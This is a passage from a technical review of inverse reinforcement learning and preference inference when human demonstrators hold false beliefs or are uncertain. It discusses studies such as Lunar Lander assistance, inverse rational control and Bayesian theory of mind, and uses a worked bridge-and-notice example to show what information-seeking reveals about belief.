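Another test modeled the common human tendency to ignore inertia. Arrow keys controlled an object's acceleration, but the simulated user acted as if they set its velocity and the object stopped when the user let go. As a result, the user kept overshooting the target or leaving the screen. From 1,000 demonstrations of each of 49 tasks, the program recovered this exact misconception and correctly left the user's true beliefs unchanged.

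All these users planned near-optimally with a fixed, false model of the dynamics, as the method assumes. Reddy and colleagues tested whether people do something similar using Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires two side thrusters and a main engine to land between two flags. After 9 to 18 practice episodes, each of twelve participants played 45 episodes unaided and 45 with the program's help, in an order that varied between participants. The nine possible landing sites served as separate tasks with known rewards.

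The game's physics depends on seven settings, including engine power and game speed. The program drew 100 random combinations of settings and weighted each by how well it explained the unaided play. Game speed mattered far more than the other six settings, and the players' actions would have been closer to optimal in a slower game than in the real one. This matches how they flew, since they seemed to underestimate gravity and often crashed into the ground.

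To help a player, the program used the fitted dynamics to work out where the player expected a key press to lead, then carried out the real action with the most similar result. Players succeeded more often and crashed less often, and both differences were statistically significant (F(1, 11) = 109.58 and 126.33, p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Players' actions rose from 18 to 84 a minute, and the average speed fell by 30 per cent.

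The results show that the fitted dynamics were useful, but they are weaker evidence that the players believed in them, because a slower and steadier lander might be easier to fly whatever the player believes. Reddy and colleagues also raise the possibility that people who know the real physics lack the mental resources to plan with it and so plan with a simpler version. The study did not test whether the method recovers what people want, because the game supplied the reward.

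The program averages over the 100 combinations of rules at every step and never updates their weights, as if the player expected the physics to be drawn afresh each time. It therefore doesn't treat the weights as doubt about which rules are true. This affects whether a walker tries the bridge. For two trips with no notice, a walker who holds a fixed q of 0.4 values trying the bridge once at 4.4 + 5 = 9.4, but taking the long route twice at 10, so they never try the bridge. The earlier walker with p = 0.4, for whom crossing either always works or never does, does try it.

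The fixed weights reflect the assumption that the player's internal dynamics stay the same during the study. Reddy and colleagues varied the order of the two conditions because players might improve with practice. Players reported little improvement when unaided. Their average agreement with "I improved over time" was 3.08, on the side of disagreement, so a fixed T̂ may have been a reasonable approximation for those 45 episodes. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) instead lets the human's policy vary over time as the person's assumptions about the robot change.

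### Inferring the reward and the false dynamics together

Tasks with known rewards are often unavailable, and Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the reward and T̂ together without them. Their program maximises the average, over the recorded steps, of:

log π(a | s) + λ log T̂(s′ | s, a)

The first term favours rewards and dynamics that make the expert's choices likely. The second favours dynamics that make the recorded transitions likely, and λ represents how accurate the researcher thinks the expert's model is. Setting λ to 0 leaves only the choices, as in Reddy and colleagues' likelihood, while setting it to 1 gives the economists' likelihood. A very large λ forces T̂ to match the recorded transitions. This amounts to assuming that the expert knew the real dynamics, at least where the record covers them.

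When λ is too small, the program can't distinguish a high reward from an over-optimistic belief. If an expert keeps moving right, the squares on the right may be valuable, or the expert may think that moving right leads somewhere better than it does.

Wei and colleagues show this in a 5-by-5 grid, where the expert walks from one corner to the opposite corner, the only rewarded square. From 100 recorded trajectories, the program estimated how the reward was shared among the squares. With λ = 0.5, it gave the correct corner a share of 0.43 and put nearly all the rest close by. With λ = 0.001, the corner's share was only 0.21, and some reward went to squares far away. The fitted dynamics also included impossible diagonal moves, which tended to point towards the goal.

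A large λ is not always best. A prior in favour of accurate dynamics was correct in the grid because the expert there had no false beliefs. For the certain walker, a large λ would make T̂ agree with the failed crossings, so the reward would have to explain the trips. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of a prior for biased human demonstrators to future work. Their algorithms also beat earlier ones in six of nine tests on simulated robots, again with settings that favoured accurate dynamics, but those tests measured how well the robots moved, not whether the program had identified the demonstrator's beliefs.

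Another way to avoid choosing a prior is to learn from examples how behaviour relates to reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) does this, and counts false beliefs among the human errors that earlier methods had to model one at a time. Its guarantees require the training examples to come from demonstrators who behave as the new one does. A program trained on people who knew about the closed bridge would therefore have no guarantee of interpreting the certain walker correctly.

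False beliefs affect people's judgements as well as their actions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of a program's behaviour, and the program learns a reward from the comparisons. A person who overestimates the program's skill might prefer a shortcut that the program can't manage. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) shows in theory and in simulations that people's mistakes about a program's abilities can lead the program to learn worse policies. In a study with human participants, priming changed both their beliefs and which behaviour they preferred.

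*RENEW* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view of human beliefs. It uses people's comparisons to correct a program's model of the dynamics, because people have strong intuitions about physics. Its example is a program whose model of a maze lets it pass through walls, an error that any person would spot. This is compatible with Reddy and colleagues' results, since someone can know that walls are solid and still misjudge a drifting spacecraft. A preference learner therefore has to decide which of a person's beliefs about the dynamics to trust, and a single λ for the whole model can't represent that distinction.

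### Inverse rational control

A demonstrator can be uncertain about the state of the world and certain of false rules at the same time. For example, an animal might be unsure whether a box contains food, watch for signs of it, and weigh those signs correctly, but be wrong about how quickly the food comes back. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) models such an animal with a POMDP whose parameters may be false. The animal updates its belief about the hidden state by Bayes' rule and uses that belief to plan, as the demonstrators in the previous section do, but never revises the parameters.

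Their test case is a foraging task used in neuroscience. Food appears and disappears at random in two boxes, and a changing colour on each box gives an unreliable sign of whether food is inside. The animal can wait, walk between the boxes, or press a button to open one. A simulated animal made the following assumptions about the task:

| Parameter | Real value | Value the animal assumed |
|---|---|---|
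| Chance per step that food appears in box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Chance per step that food appears in box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Chance per step that food disappears from box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Chance per step that food disappears from box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Colour parameters (clearer signal when further apart) | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.42 and 0.66 |

These assumptions make the animal overestimate the chance of food at some times and underestimate it at others. Just after it empties box 1, it correctly believes that the box is empty. If we ignore the colours, five steps later it puts the chance of food at 55 per cent, when the real chance is 50 per cent. After fifteen steps, it puts the chance at 66 per cent, when the real chance is 72 per cent. At both points the animal is uncertain whether the box contains food, but its probabilities are wrong because it is certain of the wrong rates.

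The experimenter sees the animal's actions and the colours, but not its beliefs, its assumed rates, or how much it dislikes pressing the button. Wu and colleagues estimate all of these with a procedure called expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps:

1. Starting from a guess at the parameters, the program works out which sequences of beliefs the animal probably had, given everything it saw and did.
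2. Holding those probabilities fixed, the program adjusts the assumed rates, the colour parameters and the action costs so that the beliefs and recorded actions together become more likely.

Each round makes the record more likely under the model, until the program reaches a maximum, which may not be the highest one. Wu and colleagues divide the animal's belief about each box into a limited number of levels to keep the calculation manageable. They also consider this realistic, because an animal would find it hard to distinguish 70 from 80 per cent confidence.

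From 5,000 time steps of simulated behaviour, the program recovered parameters close to the animal's, and its reconstruction of the animal's beliefs correlated strongly with the true ones. It overestimated how fast the animal expected food to appear and underestimated how fast the animal expected it to disappear. Those errors alone would have made the modelled animal open the boxes more often than the real one, but the program also overestimated the penalty for pressing the button, which cancelled out the effect.

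Wu and colleagues then simulated a second animal with the estimated parameters. It chose each action about as often as the original, spent similar amounts of time in each place and waited similar times between button presses. They take this as a sign that the method works, which is true for predicting behaviour. But it is also a reason for caution about inferring preferences, because two animals that differed slightly in both their beliefs and their dislike of the button behaved almost identically. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) investigates the same difficulty of separating prior beliefs from costs in perception and movement tasks.

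The 2018 method needs a manageable number of states and actions. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow, 2019) extended it to continuous movement. Daptardar and colleagues call an animal rational if it acts optimally according to its own model of the task, even if the model is wrong. To avoid repeated planning, they train a policy once across many randomly chosen sets of parameters, with the parameters as inputs. Gradient ascent can then find the parameters that best explain an animal's behaviour.

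Their example is a virtual-reality task in which an animal steers towards a place where a "firefly" has briefly flashed. In the one-dimensional version, the animal can't see its own movement, so it keeps a running estimate of its position relative to the target, with mean μ and variance σ²:

μ′ = μ + g·a and σ′² = σ² + σ₀²

In the animal's model, the gain g is how far each movement a takes it, and σ₀² is how much uncertainty each step adds. Suppose the animal believes that g is 1.2 when the true value is 1. It will stop when it thinks it has arrived, having covered only 1/1.2, or 83 per cent, of the distance. Its uncertainty about its position, σ², grows with each step, but this never makes it question g. The animal can also be wrong about σ₀, which makes it overconfident or underconfident about where it is.

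In the one-dimensional task, nearly all the true parameters lay within the 95 per cent intervals around the program's estimates. The method also worked in a two-dimensional version with continuous steering, where its estimates of the animal's changing beliefs closely matched the true ones. A 2020 version of *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* also handles sensory noise that the experimenter can't observe, and again recovers the true model of simulated agents.

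In all these tests, the simulated animal's false model differed from the truth only in the values of parameters that the program was already estimating. Real animals don't offer that advantage. Daptardar and colleagues point out that a good fit to real data would not show that an animal's policy belongs to the family of models being fitted. Fitting an animal that thought the two food boxes were connected, for example, would require a model with a parameter for the connection. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* applies similar reasoning to experiments in which a person uses a mouse to follow a target on a screen. Its method estimates how uncertain the person's perception is, how much they mind effort, and how their internal model differs from the program that moves the target.

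### The centre and spread of a prior

Each demonstrator considered so far starts with a prior over the possible dynamics. Its centre is what the demonstrator expects on average, and its spread is how much they doubt that expectation. A demonstrator who acknowledges uncertainty has a wide prior, while a confidently mistaken one has a narrow prior around a false centre. The centre and spread can vary independently, so a prior can also be wide and have a false centre.

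To see what each property does, suppose the bridge is open on one day in three, at random, and the walker has to estimate this frequency. A convenient choice of prior is the beta distribution, with which the walker reasons as if they had already seen the bridge open on A days and closed on B days. The prior's centre is A/(A + B), and its spread is narrower when A + B is larger. The walker in the earlier example, who considered every frequency equally likely, had A = B = 1.

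Four walkers who make the trip without a notice illustrate the combinations. Each has the original preferences, so the bridge is worth 2 plus 6 times the probability that it is open, and the long route is worth 5. The last column gives the most value each walker would give up per trip to learn the true frequency before choosing a route.

| Prior | A and B | Expected value of the bridge | Route chosen | Value of learning the frequency |
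|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, centred on the truth | 1 and 2 | 4 | Long route | 0.25 |
| Narrow, centred on the truth | 100 and 200 | 4 | Long route | About 0 |
| Wide, off-centre | 2 and 1 | 6 | Bridge | 0.25 |
| Narrow, off-centre | 200 and 100 | 6 | Bridge | About 0 |

On a single trip, the centre of the walker's prior over q determines the route, and the spread of that prior determines whether the walker wants to learn more about the rule. As A and B grow in the same proportion, the prior narrows to a single value of q. A demonstrator at that limit is certain of q, like the demonstrators that Reddy and colleagues model. The foraging animal is likewise certain of its rates, although it is uncertain about the food.

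If the notice reporting whether the bridge is open today is available again at a cost of 0.5, all four walkers expect a net gain of 0.5 from reading it. Even the walker who is confident of the wrong frequency knows that today's state is uncertain, so a preference learner could not infer from this walker reading the notice that they doubted the rule. In the original example, the notice was worthless to the certain walker because p = 1 left no doubt about the rule or today's state.

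Wei and colleagues' λ describes a different prior: it measures how confident the researcher is that the demonstrator's dynamics are accurate, whereas A + B measures how confident the demonstrator is. A researcher can be quite sure that a demonstrator has no doubts about a false rule while being quite unsure which false rule it is.

Economists have asked when choices alone can reveal a prior that may be off-centre. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) shows that a researcher can in principle recover the prior after establishing people's utilities and the model's other parameters. One part of the utilities is especially hard to establish without already knowing the prior, and if it remains unknown, the researcher can recover only some features of the prior. The result also assumes that there are no unobserved differences between people.

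People who are learning something new can go through several of these conditions within a few minutes. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud while they played ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players must discover for themselves. In 144 attempts, players accepted 15 false conclusions about how a game worked. One player was convinced that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, when clicking on its end was enough. On 79 occasions, players said they didn't understand a rule and offered no explanation for it.

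These counts suggest that acknowledged uncertainty was more common than confident error, but thinking aloud probably biases the counts toward that result. People mention what puzzles them, but may not mention a false assumption that seems obvious to them.

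## Information-seeking as evidence of uncertainty

People rarely think aloud, so a preference learner usually has to look for signs of doubt in their actions. One such sign is spending time, effort or money to find something out before choosing. At the bridge, usually only the unsure walker stops to read the notice. What the learner can conclude from a walker stopping or not stopping depends on how much the information was worth to that walker.

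### The value of the notice

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing, leaving out the price. At the bridge, choosing after reading the truthful notice is worth 5 + 3p without the price, and choosing without reading it is worth the larger of 2 + 6p and 5. The value of the notice is the difference:

5 + 3p − max(2 + 6p, 5) = 3 × min(p, 1 − p)

The smaller of p and 1 − p is the walker's own estimate of the chance that their best guess about the bridge is wrong. The 3 is the stakes, g, the amount lost by a wrong guess. It is therefore worth giving up at most g × min(p, 1 − p) to learn whether the bridge is open. If the gain from an open bridge, G, differs from the loss from a closed one, L, the limit is the smaller of pG and (1 − p)L.

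| Walker's probability that the bridge is open | Choice without the notice | Highest price worth paying | Reads it at a price of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Long route | 0.3 | No |
| 0.25 | Long route | 0.75 | Yes |
| 0.5 | Either | 1.5 | Yes |
| 0.75 | Bridge | 0.75 | Yes |
| 0.9 | Bridge | 0.3 | No |
| 1 | Bridge | 0 | No |

At a price of 0.5, the notice is worth reading when the smaller of p and 1 − p is above 0.5/3, which means p is between 1/6 and 5/6.

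### What looking and not looking reveal

A walker who skips the notice may still be uncertain. With p = 0.9, a walker expects 7.4 from setting off and 7.2 from reading first, so they set off, find the bridge closed and turn back, just as the certain walker does. This walker had allowed for a one-in-ten chance of that outcome but judged it too small to justify losing half a point by reading the notice. Even for a perfect planner, skipping the notice shows only that p was below 1/6 or above 5/6, and the choice of route shows which.

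Noisy choice also weakens the evidence. With α = 1, the walker with p = 0.6 is only about 1.5 times as likely as the certain walker to read the notice, so seeing someone read it is weak evidence of doubt. With α = 4, the ratio is nearly eight. A preference learner that is wrong about how noisy people's choices are will also misjudge how strongly reading the notice indicates doubt.

The price someone will pay for information depends on both their belief and their stakes. A walker with g = 3 and p = 0.75 would pay up to 0.75 for the notice, and so would a walker with g = 1.5 and p = 0.5, who has more doubt but less to lose. *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, a 2011 paper by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, illustrates the same trade-off with Harold, who crosses the campus to a library that turns out to be closed. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed a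 book badly enough to try anyway. Separating belief from stakes requires a second measurement, such as a separate estimate of the stakes.

The amount someone gives up to learn the truth puts a lower bound on their stakes. The less likely of two possibilities has a probability of at most 1/2, so anyone who knowingly gives up c to learn which is true, and does so only to choose better, must have stakes of at least 2c. A walker who gives up 0.5 points to see the notice must have at least 1 point at stake in the choice of route.

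The notice's value also depends on how accurate the walker believes it is. If they believe it is right 85 per cent of the time, its value to someone who leans towards the bridge falls to 3 × (0.85 − p), or zero if that is negative. If the notice's value must exceed 0.5 to justify reading it, the range of beliefs that justify reading shrinks from between 0.17 and 0.83 to between 0.32 and 0.68. A walker with p = 0.75 would read a notice they trusted completely but ignore this one, so a preference learner that overestimates their trust in notices will infer that they are surer about the bridge than they are.

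### Looking behind a wall

People routinely draw conclusions of this kind about one another. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested how closely a formal model could match those conclusions. They showed participants animations of a hungry student leaving an office on a small campus. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes visit, but there are only two parking places, and a building hides one of them. In a typical animation, the student can see the Korean truck nearby, walks past it and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that the student liked Mexican food best and had thought the Mexican truck was probably behind the building, although no Mexican truck ever appeared.

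The model treats the student as a belief-state planner who loses 1 point for each step and chooses actions by softmax. Each truck can have one of seven values, from −20 to 100, and the student can start with any of a range of beliefs about the hidden place. For each combination, the model computes how likely the student would be to walk the observed path, then applies Bayes' rule to get probabilities for the student's desires and beliefs.

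Sixteen people rated, on seven-point scales, how much the student liked each truck and what the student had believed at the start. The experiment had 78 trials, but the 2011 analysis used only the 54 that ended with the student eating, because many participants found unfinished paths confusing to judge. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) analysed 73 scenarios, including unfinished paths, and left out five in which no belief or desire could make the path sensible. Both papers describe the same number of scenarios, the same mix of participants and the exclusion of one man who misunderstood the instructions, so their results are best read as two analyses of one experiment.

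The 2017 paper added a second experiment with 176 people recruited online. They knew which of three food carts the agent preferred but couldn't see where the carts were. Two of the carts might be shut. In each of 19 scenarios, participants had to work out the layout from the agent's search. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the average human judgement.

| What the model assumes | Desires (2011) | Beliefs (2011) | Desires (2017) | Beliefs (2017) | Hidden carts (2017) |
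|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is uncertain and learns by looking | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows where everything is | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Agent has beliefs but never updates them | 0.61 | 0.39 | – | – | – |
| Walking costs the agent nothing | – | – | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| No mental states, only cues from motion | – | – | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model with true beliefs makes the usual IRL assumption. It infers desires fairly well because people mostly walk towards what they want, but it fails when someone goes to look and turns back, since a student who knew about the Lebanese truck would have had no reason to go. The model in which walking takes no effort infers beliefs almost as badly, as the price formula would suggest, because a detour shows how strongly someone hoped to find something only if it took effort. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum also found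 that the distance to the hidden place changed what participants inferred about the student's desires and beliefs, much as it changed the model's inferences.

Simple motion cues predicted the belief ratings in the first experiment as well as the full model did, but they needed ten fitted weights, and their predictions fell mostly into two clusters. In the second experiment, they needed 48 weights and still did much worse than the full model.

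These correlations measure agreement with human observers. The animated student had no real beliefs, so the experiments show how people interpret a search but can't show whether they interpret it correctly. Baker and colleagues acknowledge in the 2017 paper that people may assume others plan rationally even in settings where they don't.

Walking round the building lets a student both look for the Mexican truck and reach it, so a student who was certain the truck was there would take the same path as one who merely hoped so. The path alone therefore doesn't distinguish doubt from confident error. In the bridge example, the walk corresponds to setting off over the bridge, which the certain and the hopeful both do, and nothing in the animation corresponds to the notice. The 2017 paper describes a variation that would supply an equivalent, a window in the wall that lets the student see the hidden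 place but not pass through. If the window is closer than the end of the wall, the paper's model predicts that an uncertain student will sometimes go to the window first, which a certain student would have no reason to do.

### A detour towards a light

In the food-truck scenarios, the student was looking for something they might want. Motives are harder to infer when people go somewhere that gives them information but that they might also simply like. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, tested whether a program can tell these two motives apart. Inverse optimal control is the engineers' version of IRL, with costs to minimise in place of rewards.

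Their agent moves around a dark room with a light at horizontal position 5, and it sees its own position y less clearly the further it is from the light:

y = x + σ |x₁ − 5| w

Here x is the true position, x₁ its horizontal part, w random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and σ sets how bad the agent's eyesight is. With σ = 0.2, a single look has a typical error of 1 at a distance of 5 from the light and 0.2 at a distance of 1. The agent tries to keep the following total low:

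(final position − target)² + Σ [ ½u² + c (x₁ − 5)² ]

The first term penalises missing the target at the end, and u is the effort of each movement. The last term is an optional preference for the light, which penalises every moment the agent spends away from it when c is positive. Setting c = 0 removes this preference.

The agent has to move away from the target to reach the light. If it accounts for its own uncertainty when planning, it goes to the light first even when it has no liking for the light (c = 0), because it has to know where it is before it can finish on the target. Straub and colleagues also simulated an agent that ignores its uncertainty when planning. That agent heads straight for the target when c = 0 and makes the detour only when it likes the light. Uncertainty and a liking for the light can therefore lead to similar paths, and adding the liking changes the path very little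 for an agent that accounts for its uncertainty.

The program is given only the agent's path, not its noisy observations, its beliefs or the commands it sends to its muscles or motors. The program starts with a guess at σ, c and the target, and computes how an agent with those values would plan. It then follows the path step by step, keeping a bell-shaped distribution over what the agent might currently believe about its position, and calculates the probability of each new position under that distribution. It multiplies these probabilities together and adjusts the guess until the whole path is as likely as possible.

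Straub and colleagues simulated 100 trajectories of an agent with σ = 0.2 and c = 0, so only poor eyesight caused the detour. Their program recovered the target and came close to the true values of σ and c. A standard IRL method (maximum causal entropy), which has no model of the agent's beliefs, also found the target, but it got the eyesight wrong and attributed the detour to a wish to be in the right-hand part of the room.

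That result comes from a single setting, and a broader test in the paper's appendix is less one-sided. There, the program and the standard method each analysed 100 randomly chosen agents, with c between 0.01 and 1. The two estimated the liking for light about equally well, and the standard method estimated the target more accurately. It failed completely only on σ, so the belief model's clear advantage was in identifying the agent's uncertainty. The appendix did not include agents with no liking for the light, the case in which the standard method had wrongly inferred one.

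Straub and colleagues call their method a first step towards distinguishing movements made to learn from movements made to achieve something. The method approximates the agent's belief as a single bell curve, and they expect it to go wrong for beliefs with several peaks. The walker's belief about the bridge has two peaks, one at "open" and one at "closed", with nothing in between. The researcher also has to supply the form of the dynamics and the noise, and the method probably won't scale to models with many unknown parameters, where different explanations may fit equally well. In these light-dark tests, the agent was a program that planned as the method assumed and had a correct model of its own eyesight.

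### Curiosity and the horizon test

Some people read notices because they enjoy it. A walker who is certain that the bridge is open but gets 0.6 points of pleasure from reading will still stop at the notice, because stopping is worth 8.1 points and walking on is worth 8. A preference learner with no term for curiosity will wrongly infer that the walker is uncertain. People also don't always seek information most where they know least. In an experiment from *When familiarity not novelty motivates information-seeking behaviour*, participants could look up the names that went with faces, and chose to do so about 28 percentage points more often for faces they had already studied than for new ones.

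An experimenter can separate curiosity from doubt by changing only how useful the information is. Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) did this in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* by varying the horizon, the number of choices still to come. Their participants repeatedly chose between two slot machines with different, unknown average payouts. The experimenters forced the first four choices in each game, so a participant might see three payouts from one machine and only one from the other. Participants then had either one free choice or six.

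With one free choice left, anything the participant learns comes too late to use. If they still favour the less familiar machine, they must like the unfamiliar for its own sake or have some other standing reason to pick it. With six choices left, trying that machine early may improve the other five. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, which used the same task, explains that the one-choice games serve as a baseline for removing each person's general liking or dislike of ambiguity. The increase in preference for the less familiar machine from one-choice to six-choice games is therefore the evidence that participants are acting on their uncertainty.

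Wilson and colleagues found that people chose the unfamiliar machine more often with the longer horizon, and that their choices also became more variable. A preference learner that assumes the same softmax noise at both horizons could mistake the extra randomness for extra interest in the unfamiliar machine. In games where participants have seen two payouts from each machine, neither machine offers more information than the other, so a change in choices between horizons reflects only the change in randomness.

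The bridge example gives the same test if we remove the notice. The bridge is then worth trying if p is above 1/(n + 1) for n trips, so the threshold falls from 1/2 for one trip to 1/7 for six. A walker with p = 0.2 takes the long route when visiting for a day but tries the bridge when staying for a week. Someone who just likes bridges gets the same pleasure on each trip, so the length of the stay doesn't affect their choice. It also doesn't affect the choice of someone who is certain either way.

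Passing the test is stronger evidence of uncertainty than failing it is of confidence. An uncertain person may not explore more when the horizon is long, because they don't think that far ahead or don't care much about later rewards. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* found that how much people explore to gain information is related to how steeply they discount the future. Very uncertain people may also hold back. Participants in *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* generally explored the options they were less sure about, but avoided them when they were unsure about everything. The test also requires many comparable choices from each person. In a 2025 study of older adults, *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism*, each participant played 144 games, and an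 ordinary record of someone's week contains far fewer comparable choices.

### Other reasons to look or not to look

The simplest reason an uncertain demonstrator might not look is that the penalty for looking is too high. An experimenter can test this by lowering the penalty. If it were 0.05 instead of 0.5, a walker with g = 3 who planned perfectly would skip the notice only with p below 1/60 or above 59/60, so ignoring it would be much stronger evidence of near-certainty. Reading it would be weaker evidence of uncertainty, because a certain walker loses almost nothing by doing so. With α = 1, the certain walker reads the notice 48 per cent of the time at the lower penalty.

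Others avoid information because they fear what they will learn. Suppose that the walker with p = 0.6 helped to build the bridge and would suffer a loss of 5 on learning that it had closed. Reading the notice is now worth 6.3 − 0.4 × 5 = 4.3 and setting off over the bridge is worth 3.6, so they take the long route, worth 5, without learning whether the bridge is open. To a preference learner that doesn't allow for dread, the walker looks fairly sure that the bridge was closed.

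One test for dread is to put free information in the person's way and see whether they go to any trouble to avoid it. If a free notice stood on the path, this walker would give up as much as 0.2 points to avoid seeing it. A walker with no doubts would give up nothing, because they would expect to learn nothing from the notice, so giving up points to avoid it is a sign of uncertainty. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment in which French participants judged whether news headlines on contentious subjects were true, and could then pay a small fee either to get or to avoid information that settled the question. Participants were more likely to want the information when they were less confident.

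People can also search a lot without being in doubt, by consulting sources that will agree with them. Schulz, Rollwage and colleagues (2020), in *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty*, contrast someone who rejects climate change and prefers media that refute it with someone who has doubts about the science but never looks into them. A preference learner that judged uncertainty by counting searches would mistake the first person for uncertain and the second for confident.

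However, preferring agreeable sources does not by itself show bias. Suppose that the walker with p = 0.6 can ask one of two friends about the bridge. The optimist always says "open" when it is open, but also says so half the time when it is closed. The pessimist always says "closed" when it is closed, but also says so half the time when it is open. The optimist's advice is worth 0.6 to this walker and the pessimist's only 0.3, because the walker already intends to cross, so only a warning would change the plan, and the optimist's warnings are always correct. A better test uses a source that can't change anyone's mind, such as a friend who says "open" whether or not the bridge is open. That friend's advice has no value at any p, so a walker who pays for it wants reassurance or company.

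Finally, a person may be trying to resolve a different uncertainty from the one the observer assumes. Spektor and Wulff (2024), in *Predecisional information search adaptively reduces three types of uncertainty*, analysed a large set of experiments in which people could sample from risky options before choosing one. Their searches reduced uncertainty about how the options were structured, about the average reward of each, and about the calculation when the information was hard to process. A walker who reads the notice twice may be certain that it is true but be struggling to compare the routes. If separate sources cover separate facts and are equally easy to consult, the walker's first choice of source can help the observer infer what the walker is unsure about.

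### Confidence and search in experiments

The price formula predicts that people search less when they feel surer, whether or not their confidence is justified. Older evidence can't establish this, because people who believe they know more often do know more and so have less to learn. *Thinking without knowing* reviews such evidence, including a finding that consumers who believed they knew more about home-buying made less use of a website that taught the subject.

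*Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making* (2018) separated confidence from accuracy by varying the strength and variability of the visual evidence that participants judged. Highly variable evidence lowered people's confidence more than weak evidence did, even when they were equally accurate with both. When they could see more evidence before answering, 20 participants chose to do so more often in the low-confidence condition, and a preregistered replication with 50 people found the same. A follow-up that also recorded brain activity, *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* (2019), found that confidence still predicted the choice to see the evidence again after accounting for accuracy and response time (β = −0.08, p = 0.003).

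This is encouraging for a preference learner, because the learner needs to infer the demonstrator's belief. It also means that a task's real difficulty is a poor substitute for that belief.

Schulz and colleagues studied information-seeking in 370 American adults, then in another 364 to see whether the results held. Participants judged which of two flickering boxes contained more dots and rated their confidence. The difficulty was set so that each participant was right about 71 per cent of the time. They could then spend 5 or 20 points on a second, clearer look before giving a final answer, which earned 100 points if it was correct. Because few people have strong feelings about dots, dread and bias had little room to affect their choices.

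By the price formula, a second look that settled a 100-point choice would be worth 100 points times the chance of being wrong. Someone 71 per cent sure should pay up to 29 points for it, and someone 90 per cent sure should pay 5 points but not 20. The actual second look was clearer than the first but not decisive, so the true limits were lower. As predicted, people bought it less often when they were more confident (β = −2.02 in the first sample and −1.93 in the second) and when it cost more (β = −1.22 and −1.34).

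Some participants departed from this pattern, which matters for inferring belief. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire measure of dogmatism, meaning a general rigidity of belief, bought fewer second looks, although they were no more confident or accurate than anyone else. Their searching was also less closely tied to their confidence, and the gap appeared mainly when they felt unsure. As a result, they gave fewer correct final answers and earned less. The association was small (β = −0.12 across both samples), and the model that included it explained only about 1 per cent of the differences between people. *Rational inference strategies and the genesis of polarization and extremism* also found less searching among dogmatic people, in a different task.

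A preference learner that used the same price formula for everyone would tend to infer a certainty that these people don't report. It is safer to estimate how price and confidence affect each person's searching, as Schulz and colleagues did, before treating a failure to look as evidence about belief.

The headline experiment extends the link beyond simple perception. Participants' confidence was only weakly related to whether they had judged a headline correctly, but it still predicted whether they wanted to know the answer. Someone who is confidently wrong about a headline is therefore among the least likely to check it.

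*Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* noted in 2024 that few studies had examined how being over- or under-confident changes what people look up. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (2026), people diagnosed diseases after receiving no relevant knowledge, a short dose of it or a longer one. Those given the short dose asked for more information 15 percentage points less often than people given none, and 22 points less often than people given the longer dose. The study links the short dose to overconfidence. If that is the reason, searching does not decline steadily as people learn, and a preference learner can't assume that a demonstrator who knows very little will look for more information.

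## Hedging, and when uncertainty leaves no trace

Someone who can't gather information can still hedge by choosing an action that does tolerably well whichever possibility is true. In the bridge example without the notice, the long route is a hedge because it is worth 5 whether or not the bridge is open. But walkers can take it for different reasons.

A walker with p = 0.4 who maximizes expected value takes the long route because the bridge is worth only 4.4 to them. A walker with p = 0.6 also takes it if they dislike gambling enough. Economists represent this dislike, called risk aversion, with a utility function that flattens as the payoff rises, such as the logarithm. With the logarithm, the bridge has an expected utility of 0.6 ln 8 + 0.4 ln 2, or 1.525, and the long route has ln 5, or 1.609. A walker who is certain that the bridge is closed compares 2 with 5 and takes the long route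 without hedging. The safe choice therefore doesn't show that a walker is uncertain, or even whether they think the bridge is more likely to be open or closed.

Watching more trips helps only if the preference learner knows how noisy the walker's choices are. With α = 1, the walker who is certain the bridge is closed takes the long route 95 per cent of the time, and the risk-neutral walker with p = 0.4 takes it 65 per cent of the time. With α = 5, the walker with p = 0.4 also takes it 95 per cent of the time.

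It is more useful to change a payoff that matters only to someone with doubts. Suppose a free tram runs over the bridge whenever it is open, which raises the value of an open bridge from 8 to 10. The bridge is now worth 5.2 to the risk-neutral walker with p = 0.4, and its expected utility for the risk-averse walker rises to 1.659. Both switch to the bridge, but the walker who is certain it is closed does not.

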